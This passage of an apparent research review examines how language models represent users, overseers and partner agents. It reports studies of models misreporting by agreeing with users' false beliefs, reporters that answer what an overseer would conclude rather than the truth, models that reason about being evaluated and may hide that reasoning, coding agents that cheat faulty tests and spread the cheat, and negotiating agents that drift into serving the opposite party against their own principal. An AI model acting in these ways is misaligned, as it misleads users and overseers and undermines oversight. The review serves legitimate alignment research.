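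In a parallel study, 23 people talked to AI partners that were labelled either human or AI. They used more mental-state phrases with the partners labelled AI. The model did the opposite, so it was not simply copying how people behave.

### Invented users

A model's picture of a user can also include guesses. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured this with MirageBench, a benchmark of 150 invented people who each reveal three facts, typically an occupation and a hobby or two. Twelve models did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the three facts supported each claim about the user, allowing one step of common-sense inference. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with it 95% of the time about which were unsupported.

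Every model made many unsupported claims, from 35% of the total for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. The rate was 27% for gifts and 58% for homes. The tasks made some of these claims unavoidable, because nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without inventing something, and a recommendation letter has to mention achievements. But when the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences incorrect. As with the mouldy crisps, the models could apparently tell what the evidence supported but didn't apply this in the task.

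A model that describes a software engineer's flat as modern and functional has applied a rule about software engineers. These errors resemble the mistake of the four-year-olds in the bead experiment, who confidently applied a bad rule. They are neither projection nor adoption, because the invented details come from neither the model's own situation nor the user.

Stored profiles could make the problem worse. In a pilot with two of the invented people, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who had since described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. But the models had instructions to keep earlier attributes, so the growth itself is unsurprising.

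Asking the models to check their own answers helps only partly. Most could rank their answers by how much they had invented. But Qwen3-8B flagged only 13% of its claims while Kimi K2.5 flagged 58%, even though the judge found more unsupported claims in Qwen's answers.

### When the user's view replaces the model's own

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what its user believes or wants to hear. It is a form of adoption when the model changes its answer to a factual question to match the user's belief.

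The assistant that logged the budget file's move gives a 95% probability that the file is in Archive, and it represents the user as believing the file is in Drafts. The user now writes "it's in Drafts, isn't it?" A user who has seen nothing since Monday would write this wherever the file is now, so the message isn't evidence of its location, and the estimate should stay at 95%. Suppose instead that the user may have moved the file back, which makes the message 1.5 times as likely if the file is in Drafts. The odds of Drafts against Archive then rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, and the probability of Archive falls to about 93%. The assistant should say "Archive" in both cases. If it says "Drafts", it has given the user's belief far more weight than the user's knowledge justifies.

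A model may agree with a user because the user is right, so agreement alone does not show sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) therefore asks the same question with and without the user's stated belief, and counts only answers that change because of it. *BASIL* (2025) also measures how much the answer shifts when the same belief is attributed to a third party. The difference between the shifts for the user and the third party shows how much extra weight the model gives a belief because the user holds it.

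Preference training gives models an incentive to agree with users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reviews evidence that both people and the programs trained to predict their preferences give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. An honest model and an agreeable one give the same answer when the user is right, so they earn the same reward. When the user is wrong, the agreeable model earns more unless the rater notices the mistake.

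In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The user's claimed expertise, beginner or advanced, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues found newer models more sensitive to credibility, though they varied the source of the claim rather than the user's expertise. They took questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the source and the user supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

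A low rate of sycophancy can also be a sign of stubbornness. In another comparison, Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so the figures are not rates of sycophancy. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder both to mislead and to correct. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good information.

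### Long conversations and memory

Test questions contain little about the user, but a real assistant may have weeks of conversation to draw on. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on personal conflicts with and without this history, and a judge model checked whether the advice ever said the user was in the wrong.

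Short memory profiles summarising the user had the largest effect on three of the models, increasing agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic rather than the user's own, so some of the effect does not depend on a user model.

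Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and participants rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The history made the explanations mirror a participant's views more closely only if the model had inferred those views correctly.

A model's sycophancy seems to depend more on what a conversation contains than on how long it is. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an experiment by Prasad with more than 80,000 trials on six models. Length reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller models. Whether the earlier conversation consisted mostly of agreement or of correction had a much larger effect.

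Models with memory can also lose track of whose belief is whose. *Recalling Too Well* (Sun et al., 2026) found that compressing conversations into memory preserved users' misconceptions but dropped the context that had clarified them, which increased sycophancy. For instance, an assistant might shorten "the user thought the budget was in Drafts, but it had moved" to "budget: Drafts", leaving nothing in its notes to mark this as the user's old belief.

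### Adopting a view or hiding one's own

A model that agrees with a false claim may have lost its own estimate, or it may have kept the estimate and given the user a different answer. The reply is the same in both cases, but other observations can distinguish them.

| Test | If the model has adopted the user's view | If the model is hiding its own |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that only a grader will see the answer | It still gives the user's answer | It returns to its own answer |
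| Read its activations while it agrees | They treat the claim as true | They still mark the claim as false |
| Give it a task that depends on the answer | It acts on the user's view | It acts on its own estimate |

In the first test, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions, which suggests adoption. The team checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer. But they also told the models in both conditions that only correctness would affect the score, so the models had little stated reason to please anyone. A model that learned from raters to agree with users might also keep doing so regardless of who reads the answer.

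In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that in twelve open models, largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement on its own and to a user's false opinion. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging standalone statements (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. Meta's update from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 cut sycophancy to a tenth of its earlier level, yet the shared heads remained, so further training can change how a model responds to the error signal without removing it.

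Both results make sense if a model weighs its own knowledge against the user's claim and gives the claim too much weight. The model would then fully adopt the claim in its answer without trying to hide what it knows, and its knowledge would still be visible in the activations. Silencing the heads would remove much of the evidence against the claim, which could explain the jump to 81%. But the two tests used different models, so each reading could be right about the models it was based on.

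The third test matters most in practice. If an assistant agrees that the budget is in Drafts but then opens Archive to attach the file to an email, it has kept its own estimate of where the file is.

### What the overseer would conclude

An overseer's beliefs, like a user's, can replace the model's own. The overseer usually supplies the answers treated as correct in training, and can be mistaken. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the resulting problem.

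"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the cameras will show. To do this well, it may have to represent things that the cameras don't show, for instance that a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The developers train a second part, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. They ask it whether the diamond is still there, and score its answers against the conclusions of people who watch the video.

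This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, cameras working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | No | No | No |
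| Diamond stolen, photograph over the lens | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two situations, both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal. More examples of the same kind can't favour either reporter, just as more shared trials can't reveal the leak. Careful developers would train only on cases that people can judge reliably, which leaves out the third situation. If some labels from cases where the thief fooled people get in anyway, they favour the human simulator. For example, if people label 1,000 cases and the thief has fooled them in 20, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 980.

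The human simulator needs a good model of the overseer's beliefs and answers from those beliefs instead of the system's own. This is sycophancy towards whoever wrote the labels, and it is harder to detect because the overseer believes the answers. Christiano and colleagues sought a method that works even in the worst case, and did not claim that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

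### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to give labellers more cameras, more time or help from other AI systems, so that they are fooled less often. But a human simulator can then simulate a better-informed labeller, and it still gives the wrong answer wherever the predictor represents something that this labeller would miss.

Training could also favour the simpler or faster reporter, in the hope that reading off a fact is simpler or faster than simulating a person. This fails if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, because translating between the two may then be long and complicated. A system that deals with people may already contain a model of them, which would also make the human simulator easy to build.

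Developers could instead supply the missing contrast by staging thefts. They would put a photograph over the camera lens, show the video to people who don't know about the photograph, and train the reporter on the true answer. This rules out a reporter that simulates those people. However, a reporter that simulates the developers, who do know, would still match every label. This reporter and a truthful one would give different answers only in cases that fool the developers too, and the developers cannot stage those cases.

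Researchers could also bypass the reporter and look for truth in the activations. Garg's reanalysis gives this some support. Probes trained on statements about which number is larger or smaller were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that used only the wording was 49% accurate. The probes had therefore detected something more general than wording. But people can check both kinds of statement, so the labels don't distinguish "true" from "what an informed person would call true", and the probes could have detected either.

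Other methods turn activations into text. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a program that answers questions about a model's activations and reveals some information that the model itself fails to report, such as its use of hidden hints. In another method, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, one copy of a model describes the activations in words and a second copy reconstructs them from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information, but training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. The explanations did become more informative during training. However, researchers can check them only where they have another way of knowing the answer, so they again can't check the cases where a wrong explanation would fool them.

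### Models that reason about their evaluators

An assistant can use a good model of its overseer's beliefs to inform or to deceive. If it represents what a reviewer has not seen, it can point them to a log entry they missed, or choose a false answer that they won't question. Making models worse at representing overseers would therefore also make their explanations worse.

Models reason about the people and programs that evaluate them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined written reasoning from a stage of the company's o3 model's training, in which reinforcement learning was meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases where the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although such tests were not part of the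 training. Reasoning about scoring and monitoring in general also became more common, including in tests of ability. This did not consistently make the model behave better or worse.

Such reasoning makes later training ambiguous in the same way as the diamond labels. Whenever the grader judges correctly, a model that acts well because it cares about the user earns the same reward as one that acts well because it predicts what the grader wants. The two could act differently once the second model predicts that nobody will check.

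After alignment training, in a test that put the model under pressure to falsify records, reasoning about evaluation fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The OpenAI researchers could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such reasoning down. They warn that training directly against this reasoning could teach models to hide it, a problem that also arises with fine-tuning against deception. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, with confirmed cases in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

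Models may also respond differently to particular people who study them. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same tasks from 280 supposed users. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in a dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known people in AI than with members of the public, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

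Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident when the user was identified as Askell than with ordinary users. The cause is unknown. Companies are unlikely to have trained models to do this, and the models may associate the names with text about AI safety, where doubts about models are common. An evaluation that uses invented names would miss the effect. Reading the models' reasoning may not reveal it either, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in under 2% of cases, although their answers shifted.

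## When agents copy the agents they talk to

Companies are building AI agents that book, buy and negotiate with one another. A user who hears a model agree with a mistake may notice and correct it, but another agent often won't. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, found that agents in such exchanges sometimes drop their assigned role and talk as if they had their partner's. They call this *echoing*. It is a form of adoption, since the partner's role replaces the agent's own.

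### A customer who talks like the hotel

In the hotel version of the study, one model acts for a customer and another for a hotel. Each has its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and they communicate only through ordinary messages. The customer's agent wants a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. Breakfast and late checkout earn it three points each. The hotel's agent earns points for profit and for selling extras.

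In one conversation, the hotel's agent offers to add late checkout to Room 103 for $20, raising the price from $140 to $160. Under these rules, the customer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, should refuse. It would gain 10 points for a price of $140, but at $160 it would lose 10 points for the price and gain 3 for late checkout, so accepting lowers its score by 17 points. Instead, it replies "I've saved that offer for you", tells the hotel that it will be getting Room 103, and asks if it can help with anything else. The hotel's agent books the room at $160.

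Echoing doesn't always lose the customer as much money. In another conversation, the customer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, bargained the price down to $140 and gave the customer's name as John Smith. It echoed the hotel only after the hotel had confirmed the booking, when it sent the confirmation back, addressed to Mr. Smith, and said it looked forward to welcoming him. In a car sale, the customer's agent took on the dealer's voice and offered to "include" a backup camera for a total of $35,000, which was $1,000 less than the dealer had asked. The dealer's agent accepted. The rate of echoing therefore measures how often agents confuse their roles, not how much money they lose.

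### How often agents echo

Shekkizhar and colleagues also set up car sales and supply-chain purchases. They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o then read each conversation and judged whether either agent had taken on the other's role, and in which message this began. It agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time. The exact rates still depend on the judge. On one set of conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%.

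Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every setting, while GPT-5 did so in only 2–10%. Other models varied widely between settings. GPT-4o, for example, echoed in 17% of supply-chain purchases and 58% of car sales. Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly. Models that reasoned echoed 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% of the time at low, medium and high effort, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't.

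Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so a short test could easily miss it. Counting completed deals would miss it too, because every case the researchers counted came from a conversation that ended in a deal. They looked for echoing only in those conversations, which made up about 93% of the total.

### Reminding an agent who it is

Clearer instructions helped some models but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed above 60% with every version. The shortest version identified the model only as a customer agent. The longest added that it represented the customer's interests alone and was not responsible for the hotel's success. This is a contrastive signal because it distinguishes the agent's goals from its partner's.

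An instruction at the start may lose influence as the conversation grows, so Shekkizhar and colleagues also had the agent restate its role in every reply. Each reply had two fields, the first for the role (such as "customer agent") and the second for the message. With this format, echoing fell to 9%. But the test left out the Gemini models, which had trouble combining the format with their tools. The model that echoed most was a Gemini model, and some of the remaining models had rarely echoed in the first place, so the drop from about 33% to 9% overstates the benefit.

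Where the reminder appears also matters. In another attempt, the researchers added it to the agent's own previous message every few turns. One customer's agent that was already talking like a hotel kept doing so and ended its next message with a copy of the reminder, treating it as part of how it was supposed to write.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed the labels on the conversation instead. They simulated conversations between a client, who has an invented personality and a problem, and a responder who listens. Chat models normally see messages labelled "user" and "assistant". If both agents receive the same labelled transcript, the client can find its own lines under "user" and the responder's advice under "assistant", the label it was trained to write under. One client who wanted help with her savings soon asked the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

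SPASM stores only who said what, and rewrites the labels before each turn. If C is the client and R the responder, the client sees

C → SELF, R → PARTNER,

and the responder sees

R → SELF, C → PARTNER.

The words and their order stay the same. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which human raters found echoing without this step.

| Client | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
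|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Qwen-Plus | 9 | 33 | 19 |

With the rewritten labels, the raters found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. An automatic judge still flagged 3–24% of the conversations, but the raters rejected all of these flags. When Luo and Laban asked clients about their values, emotions and motivation during the conversation, the labels also made their answers mostly more consistent with those they had given beforehand, although DeepSeek's answers about motivation did not improve significantly.

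Correct labels are apparently not enough to prevent echoing in every model. The code for the failed reminder in *Echoing* already put each agent's own messages under "assistant", but the agents still echoed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear why labels solved the problem in only one of them.

Corrections might also work better if they are specific about what has gone wrong. In Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, models played students with ADHD but gradually showed fewer of the assigned symptoms. A general reminder to stay in character reduced this drift by 22–27%, and repeating the full description reduced it by 35–38%. Telling the model which behaviours it was underplaying or overplaying reduced it by 87%. However, the program that wrote these specific instructions used the same ratings as the researchers used to score the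 drift, which probably gave this method an advantage.

### Why customers turn into sellers

An agent may echo its partner because it has lost track of which side of the conversation is its own. It may also do so because developers train chat models to serve people, so a customer's agent goes back to serving its partner. Or it may be too accommodating, as sycophantic models are with their users.

Accommodation is a poor explanation for some of the cases. In one supply-chain conversation, the seller's agent said it had no details about a type of battery cell. The customer's agent, a version of OpenAI's o3, then wrote its own sales proposal, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. Accommodating the seller doesn't explain why the customer's agent would start selling batteries. The car buyer who set the dealer's price wasn't accommodating the dealer either.

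The evidence for the effect of assistant training is better. Customers' agents did most of the echoing in all three settings, as expected if the seller's role is more familiar to models. One customer's agent even called the hotel "the user" in its written reasoning. But the comparison between customers and sellers is not quite fair, because Shekkizhar and colleagues chose models that echo little to play the sellers.

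Other studies find that assistants are poor at playing users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to write the user's side of real conversations and found that better assistants were worse at playing users. They compared models by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On messages from a separate set of real users, the assistant version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.3, and a version trained on users' messages scored 7.4. This training worked better when it started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

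Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the user's role. They had the model reflect on the same conversation once as the user and once as the assistant, then averaged the difference in activations over many conversations. This direction pointed away from most assistant traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative. When the model played a user, its activation along this direction weakened as the conversation went on, which could help explain why echoing starts late. But the team studied mainly one small model and did not measure echoing.

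Neither the amount of assistant training nor model size can fully explain echoing. GPT-5 is a highly trained assistant and rarely echoes. The two open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, echoed in only 11.5% and 9.1% of conversations, less often than several larger commercial models. But a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. When Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents play doctors and patients, the smaller Llama echoed in 30% of conversations, more than any other model, while most models didn't echo at all, perhaps because a doctor's authority makes the roles clearer.

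Models can also drift away from the assistant's role. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models from ten organisations lost some of their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions. A single exchange aimed at restoring it was enough. It seems more likely that the starting role weakens as other text accumulates than that models are constantly drawn towards the assistant's role.

The SPASM results suggest that confusion between self and other contributes to echoing, because changing the labels stopped it without any change to the models' training. But the new labels also moved the responder's advice out of the assistant's place, so they may have worked by removing a cue to act as an assistant. Training and confusion probably both contribute, with training inclining models towards the service role and unclear labels or a long conversation making it easier for them to lose their assigned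 role.

When a customer's agent starts to talk like the seller it is dealing with, it could be copying the seller or falling back on its habits as an assistant. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having two customers' agents agree on a hotel room to share. If one of them started to talk like hotel staff, it could not have copied this from its partner.

### Designers and programmers

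Copying is harder to judge when agents are supposed to build on each other's work. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, paired a designer, meant to suggest how to build a program, with a programmer, meant to reply only with code in C. Twelve pairs of open models worked on a game about Fibonacci numbers for up to 10,000 rounds. The researchers measured how much of each designer's message reappeared in the programmer's reply, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a word-for-word copy).

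In several pairs the overlap rose to 1 and stayed there, meaning that the agents repeated each other word for word. In two other pairs, the designer and the programmer swapped roles after a few rounds. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 were among the pairs that repeated each other, but they were the only pair that wrote a correct program and kept it to the end. Only 3.3% of their turns contained code that compiled, because most of the other turns explained how to compile and run the program. Two copies of Qwen3 kept their roles apart and their code always compiled, but it was never the right program.

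Three more pairs started with a correct program and lost it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds, usually after the designer brought up a related topic. Copying might have helped them, since a pair that only repeats itself keeps what it has, but such a pair would also keep any mistake it started with.

The overlap score can't show who is copying whom. Once two agents are in a loop, each could be copying its partner or repeating itself, and the text would be the same. The agents also had only one task, and any that have finished it but must keep talking for thousands of rounds have little left to do except repeat themselves.

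### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also copy what their teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which the expected answer for one test is wrong, so a correct program fails that test. An agent can report the fault or cheat by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Exploiting a flaw in the grading like this is called *reward hacking*, and every agent's instructions forbade it.

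Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, the record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and the instructions explained this. The table shows how often agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in several of the 17 experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no sentence about acceptance | 6 |
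| No teammates, only the sentence about acceptance | 44 |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 64 |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96 |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68 |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34 |

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take acceptance as permission. Their written reasoning often gave this as the reason, and the label clearly had an effect. But it was poor evidence that the rule no longer applied. The label was automatic, so a cheat that passed the tests would be accepted whether or not the rule was still in force:

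P(accepted | cheating allowed) / P(accepted | cheating forbidden) = 1 / 1 = 1.

A ratio of 1 means that seeing the label should not make an agent more confident that cheating is allowed. An agent could still reason that its teammates know what the team tolerates, but that reasoning fails if the teammate was penalised. Inferred permission therefore can't explain why 68% copied the cheat after the audit.

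Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, and the teammate's code shows a solution that passes. This explains why agents copied cheats that carried no sign of approval. It may also explain why 34% cheated after the reviewer's rejections, but that figure is hard to interpret because the share of agents that cheated without seeing a cheat ranged from 0% to 44% across experiments. Rejection seems to reduce cheating, but not enough to undo the effect of seeing the code.

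The agents copied a strategy rather than text. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat by another agent than one written by the researchers (48 of 84 compared with 11 of 84), perhaps because the other agent ran the same model and its code resembled what they would have written. Attributing the cheat to someone else had a smaller effect. All 84 agents copied it when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

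An agent can adopt a behaviour in this way without confusing itself with the other agent. It can know that a teammate wrote the cheat and decide to use it. That explanation doesn't fit a customer's agent that welcomes the hotel to its own hotel, because the agent is speaking as if it were the hotel.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

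The habit didn't always last. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, but this may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on small open models passed their cheating on to stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

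## Training models to represent self and other alike

Most of the remedies described so far keep an agent's model of itself apart from its models of others. A few researchers want to bring the two closer, so that a system treats others as it treats itself. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, apply this idea to deception. A system has little reason to deceive itself, so they train language models to process text about another person in the same way as text about the models themselves.

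Part of the inspiration comes from brain studies cited by Carauleanu and colleagues. People who had performed extremely altruistic acts showed more similar brain activity for their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less similar activity for their own pain and other people's. These are only correlations, and sharing someone's pain is different from sharing their beliefs. It would be good if an assistant cared about its user's time as much as its own, but it would be projecting if it also assumed that the user had seen the budget file being moved.

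### Does learning produce empathy by default?

Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that some overlap might arise without special training. An animal experiences rewards, such as the taste of food, in only a tiny fraction of the situations it can imagine. To plan, it needs a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the reward in situations it has not experienced. The input to this function is the brain's internal description of a situation. If the brain described "I am eating" and "somebody else is eating" in unrelated ways, it would have to learn every such concept twice, so it probably describes them similarly. A reward model that gives similar values to similar descriptions will then predict some reward when somebody else eats, even if the animal's actual rewards are entirely selfish.

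If this is right, animals should feel more empathy for others that resemble them, and empathy should be common among mammals. Millidge cites evidence for both. People empathise less with more distantly related species, and rats will give up food if pulling the lever for it also shocks another rat. But evolution could have produced the same pattern by favouring animals that help their relatives, so the evidence doesn't show that empathy arises without being selected for.

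In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Steven Byrnes replies that although the two situations have something in common, this isn't enough to produce shared feelings. Tofu and feta look similar, and people can pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone like feta. Similarly, eating tofu and watching a friend eat it both involve tofu, but only the person eating it tastes anything or feels full.

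Byrnes argues that the brain has to represent one's own eating and Ahmed's eating differently enough to predict their different consequences, or people would start chewing whenever Ahmed ate. The reward model can use that difference. Reward arrives when one eats but not when Ahmed eats, so learning adjusts the model until it predicts reward only for one's own eating.

A small example shows how both arguments can be right at different times. Suppose a reward model predicts a reward of w_food + w_self when the agent eats and w_food when somebody else eats. The agent gets a reward of 10 for each of its own meals. If both weights start at 0 and the agent has seen only its own meals, gradient descent raises both to 5, so the model predicts a reward of 5 when somebody else eats, which is the empathy Millidge describes. Then the agent watches others eat and gets no reward. Each of their meals lowers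 w_food, while its own meals keep the sum near 10, so w_food ends up at 0 and w_self at 10. As with the self-other leak, the agent's own meals determine only the sum of the weights, and other people's meals are needed to determine each one.

Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one. He also accepts that some overlap in meaning between thoughts about oneself and others lasts, since thinking about anyone eating tofu activates the idea of tofu. He agrees that people often simulate how others feel, but denies that this makes them care.

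But adults do care about other people, so something must stop learning from removing empathy. Byrnes raised this problem himself in the discussion under Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. He suspects that the brain detects when a thought is a simulation of somebody else and then withholds the error signal. Millidge answered that people do lose some empathy through repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another mechanism may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward accordingly. The two are close to agreement, because both rely on a mechanism beyond the reward model.

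In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, one commenter suggested that no such mechanism is needed if kindness is usually rewarded, because other people's welfare would keep predicting one's own reward. Byrnes replied that adults quickly drop childhood habits that no longer suit their situation, so this would explain kindness only while it was rewarded.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, a speculative essay, compares the brain to a computer that stores predictions of other people's emotions at the same memory address as predictions of its own. On this view, people feel whatever is stored there unless a contrastive signal marks it as somebody else's. The essay doesn't explain why learning wouldn't produce this signal every time, but it suggests that evolution kept the arrangement because feeling with others helps people cooperate.

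Millidge also concedes that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect in an AI system, but he sees it as a starting point that developers could strengthen through training. They would need to strengthen the right form of it. As another commenter pointed out, an agent that simulates a chocolate lover may start wanting chocolate for itself instead of wanting the other person to have it. The two would then compete if chocolate were scarce.

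### A network that mirrors distress

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for this kind of overlap in small neural networks. Mirror neurons, first found in monkeys, are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. In Wyrick's game, Frog and Toad hop across a landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player helps, and the screen scrolls only if both keep moving. The network takes the state of the game as 100 numbers and outputs whether Frog should hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help Toad. It was trained on millions of game states that a program labelled with roughly the best action.

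Wyrick scored each artificial neuron by

mirror score = min(Δ_Frog, Δ_Toad),

where each Δ is the rise in the neuron's average activation when that player is in distress. One neuron rose from 0.0027 to 0.0393 when Toad was in distress and slightly further when Frog was, so its score was 0.0366. Another rose when Toad was in distress but fell when Frog was, which made its score negative.

The average score peaked early in training, when the network had just become competent, and then declined while its performance kept improving. This is the pattern we would expect from Byrnes's argument, although the network learned from labelled actions and had no reward model.

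Wyrick also traced the connections in one trained network. The mirror neurons fed mainly into a unit that made Frog leap, which gets Frog past rough ground, so distress in either player pushed Frog towards saving itself. Two units made Frog help. One took input only from neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress. The other took input from both these neurons and mirror neurons, but its strongest input also came from a neuron that responded to Toad.

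Wyrick considers this combination a form of empathy. But the network helped because helping was labelled as the correct answer, so we can learn little from the result about whether mirroring creates a motive to help. It does suggest that a shared representation of distress isn't enough to produce the right action, because Frog also has to know who is in trouble.

### Self-other overlap fine-tuning

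If learning tends to separate self from other, a developer who wants them to overlap has to train for it. Carauleanu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. They run the model once on each prompt and record the output of the attention heads in one layer, such as layer 19 in the smallest model.
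3. They compute the average squared difference between the two sets of activations, L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)², where a comes from the prompt about the model and b from the prompt about Bob.
4. They use gradient descent to lower L by adjusting a small set of added weights, and repeat this with other items and wordings.

If the activations were three numbers long, say (0.4, −0.2, 1.0) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.6), the squared differences would be 0.09, 0 and 0.16, and the loss would be their mean, about 0.083. The training does not label any answer as honest or deceptive.

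The loss pulls the representations of matched prompts together but doesn't push any others apart, so a model could reduce it to zero by representing every prompt the same way, which is called representational collapse. This didn't happen, probably because the team computed the loss at a single layer and used prompts about one narrow situation. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, the smallest model stayed at about 7.3, while the other two fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5.

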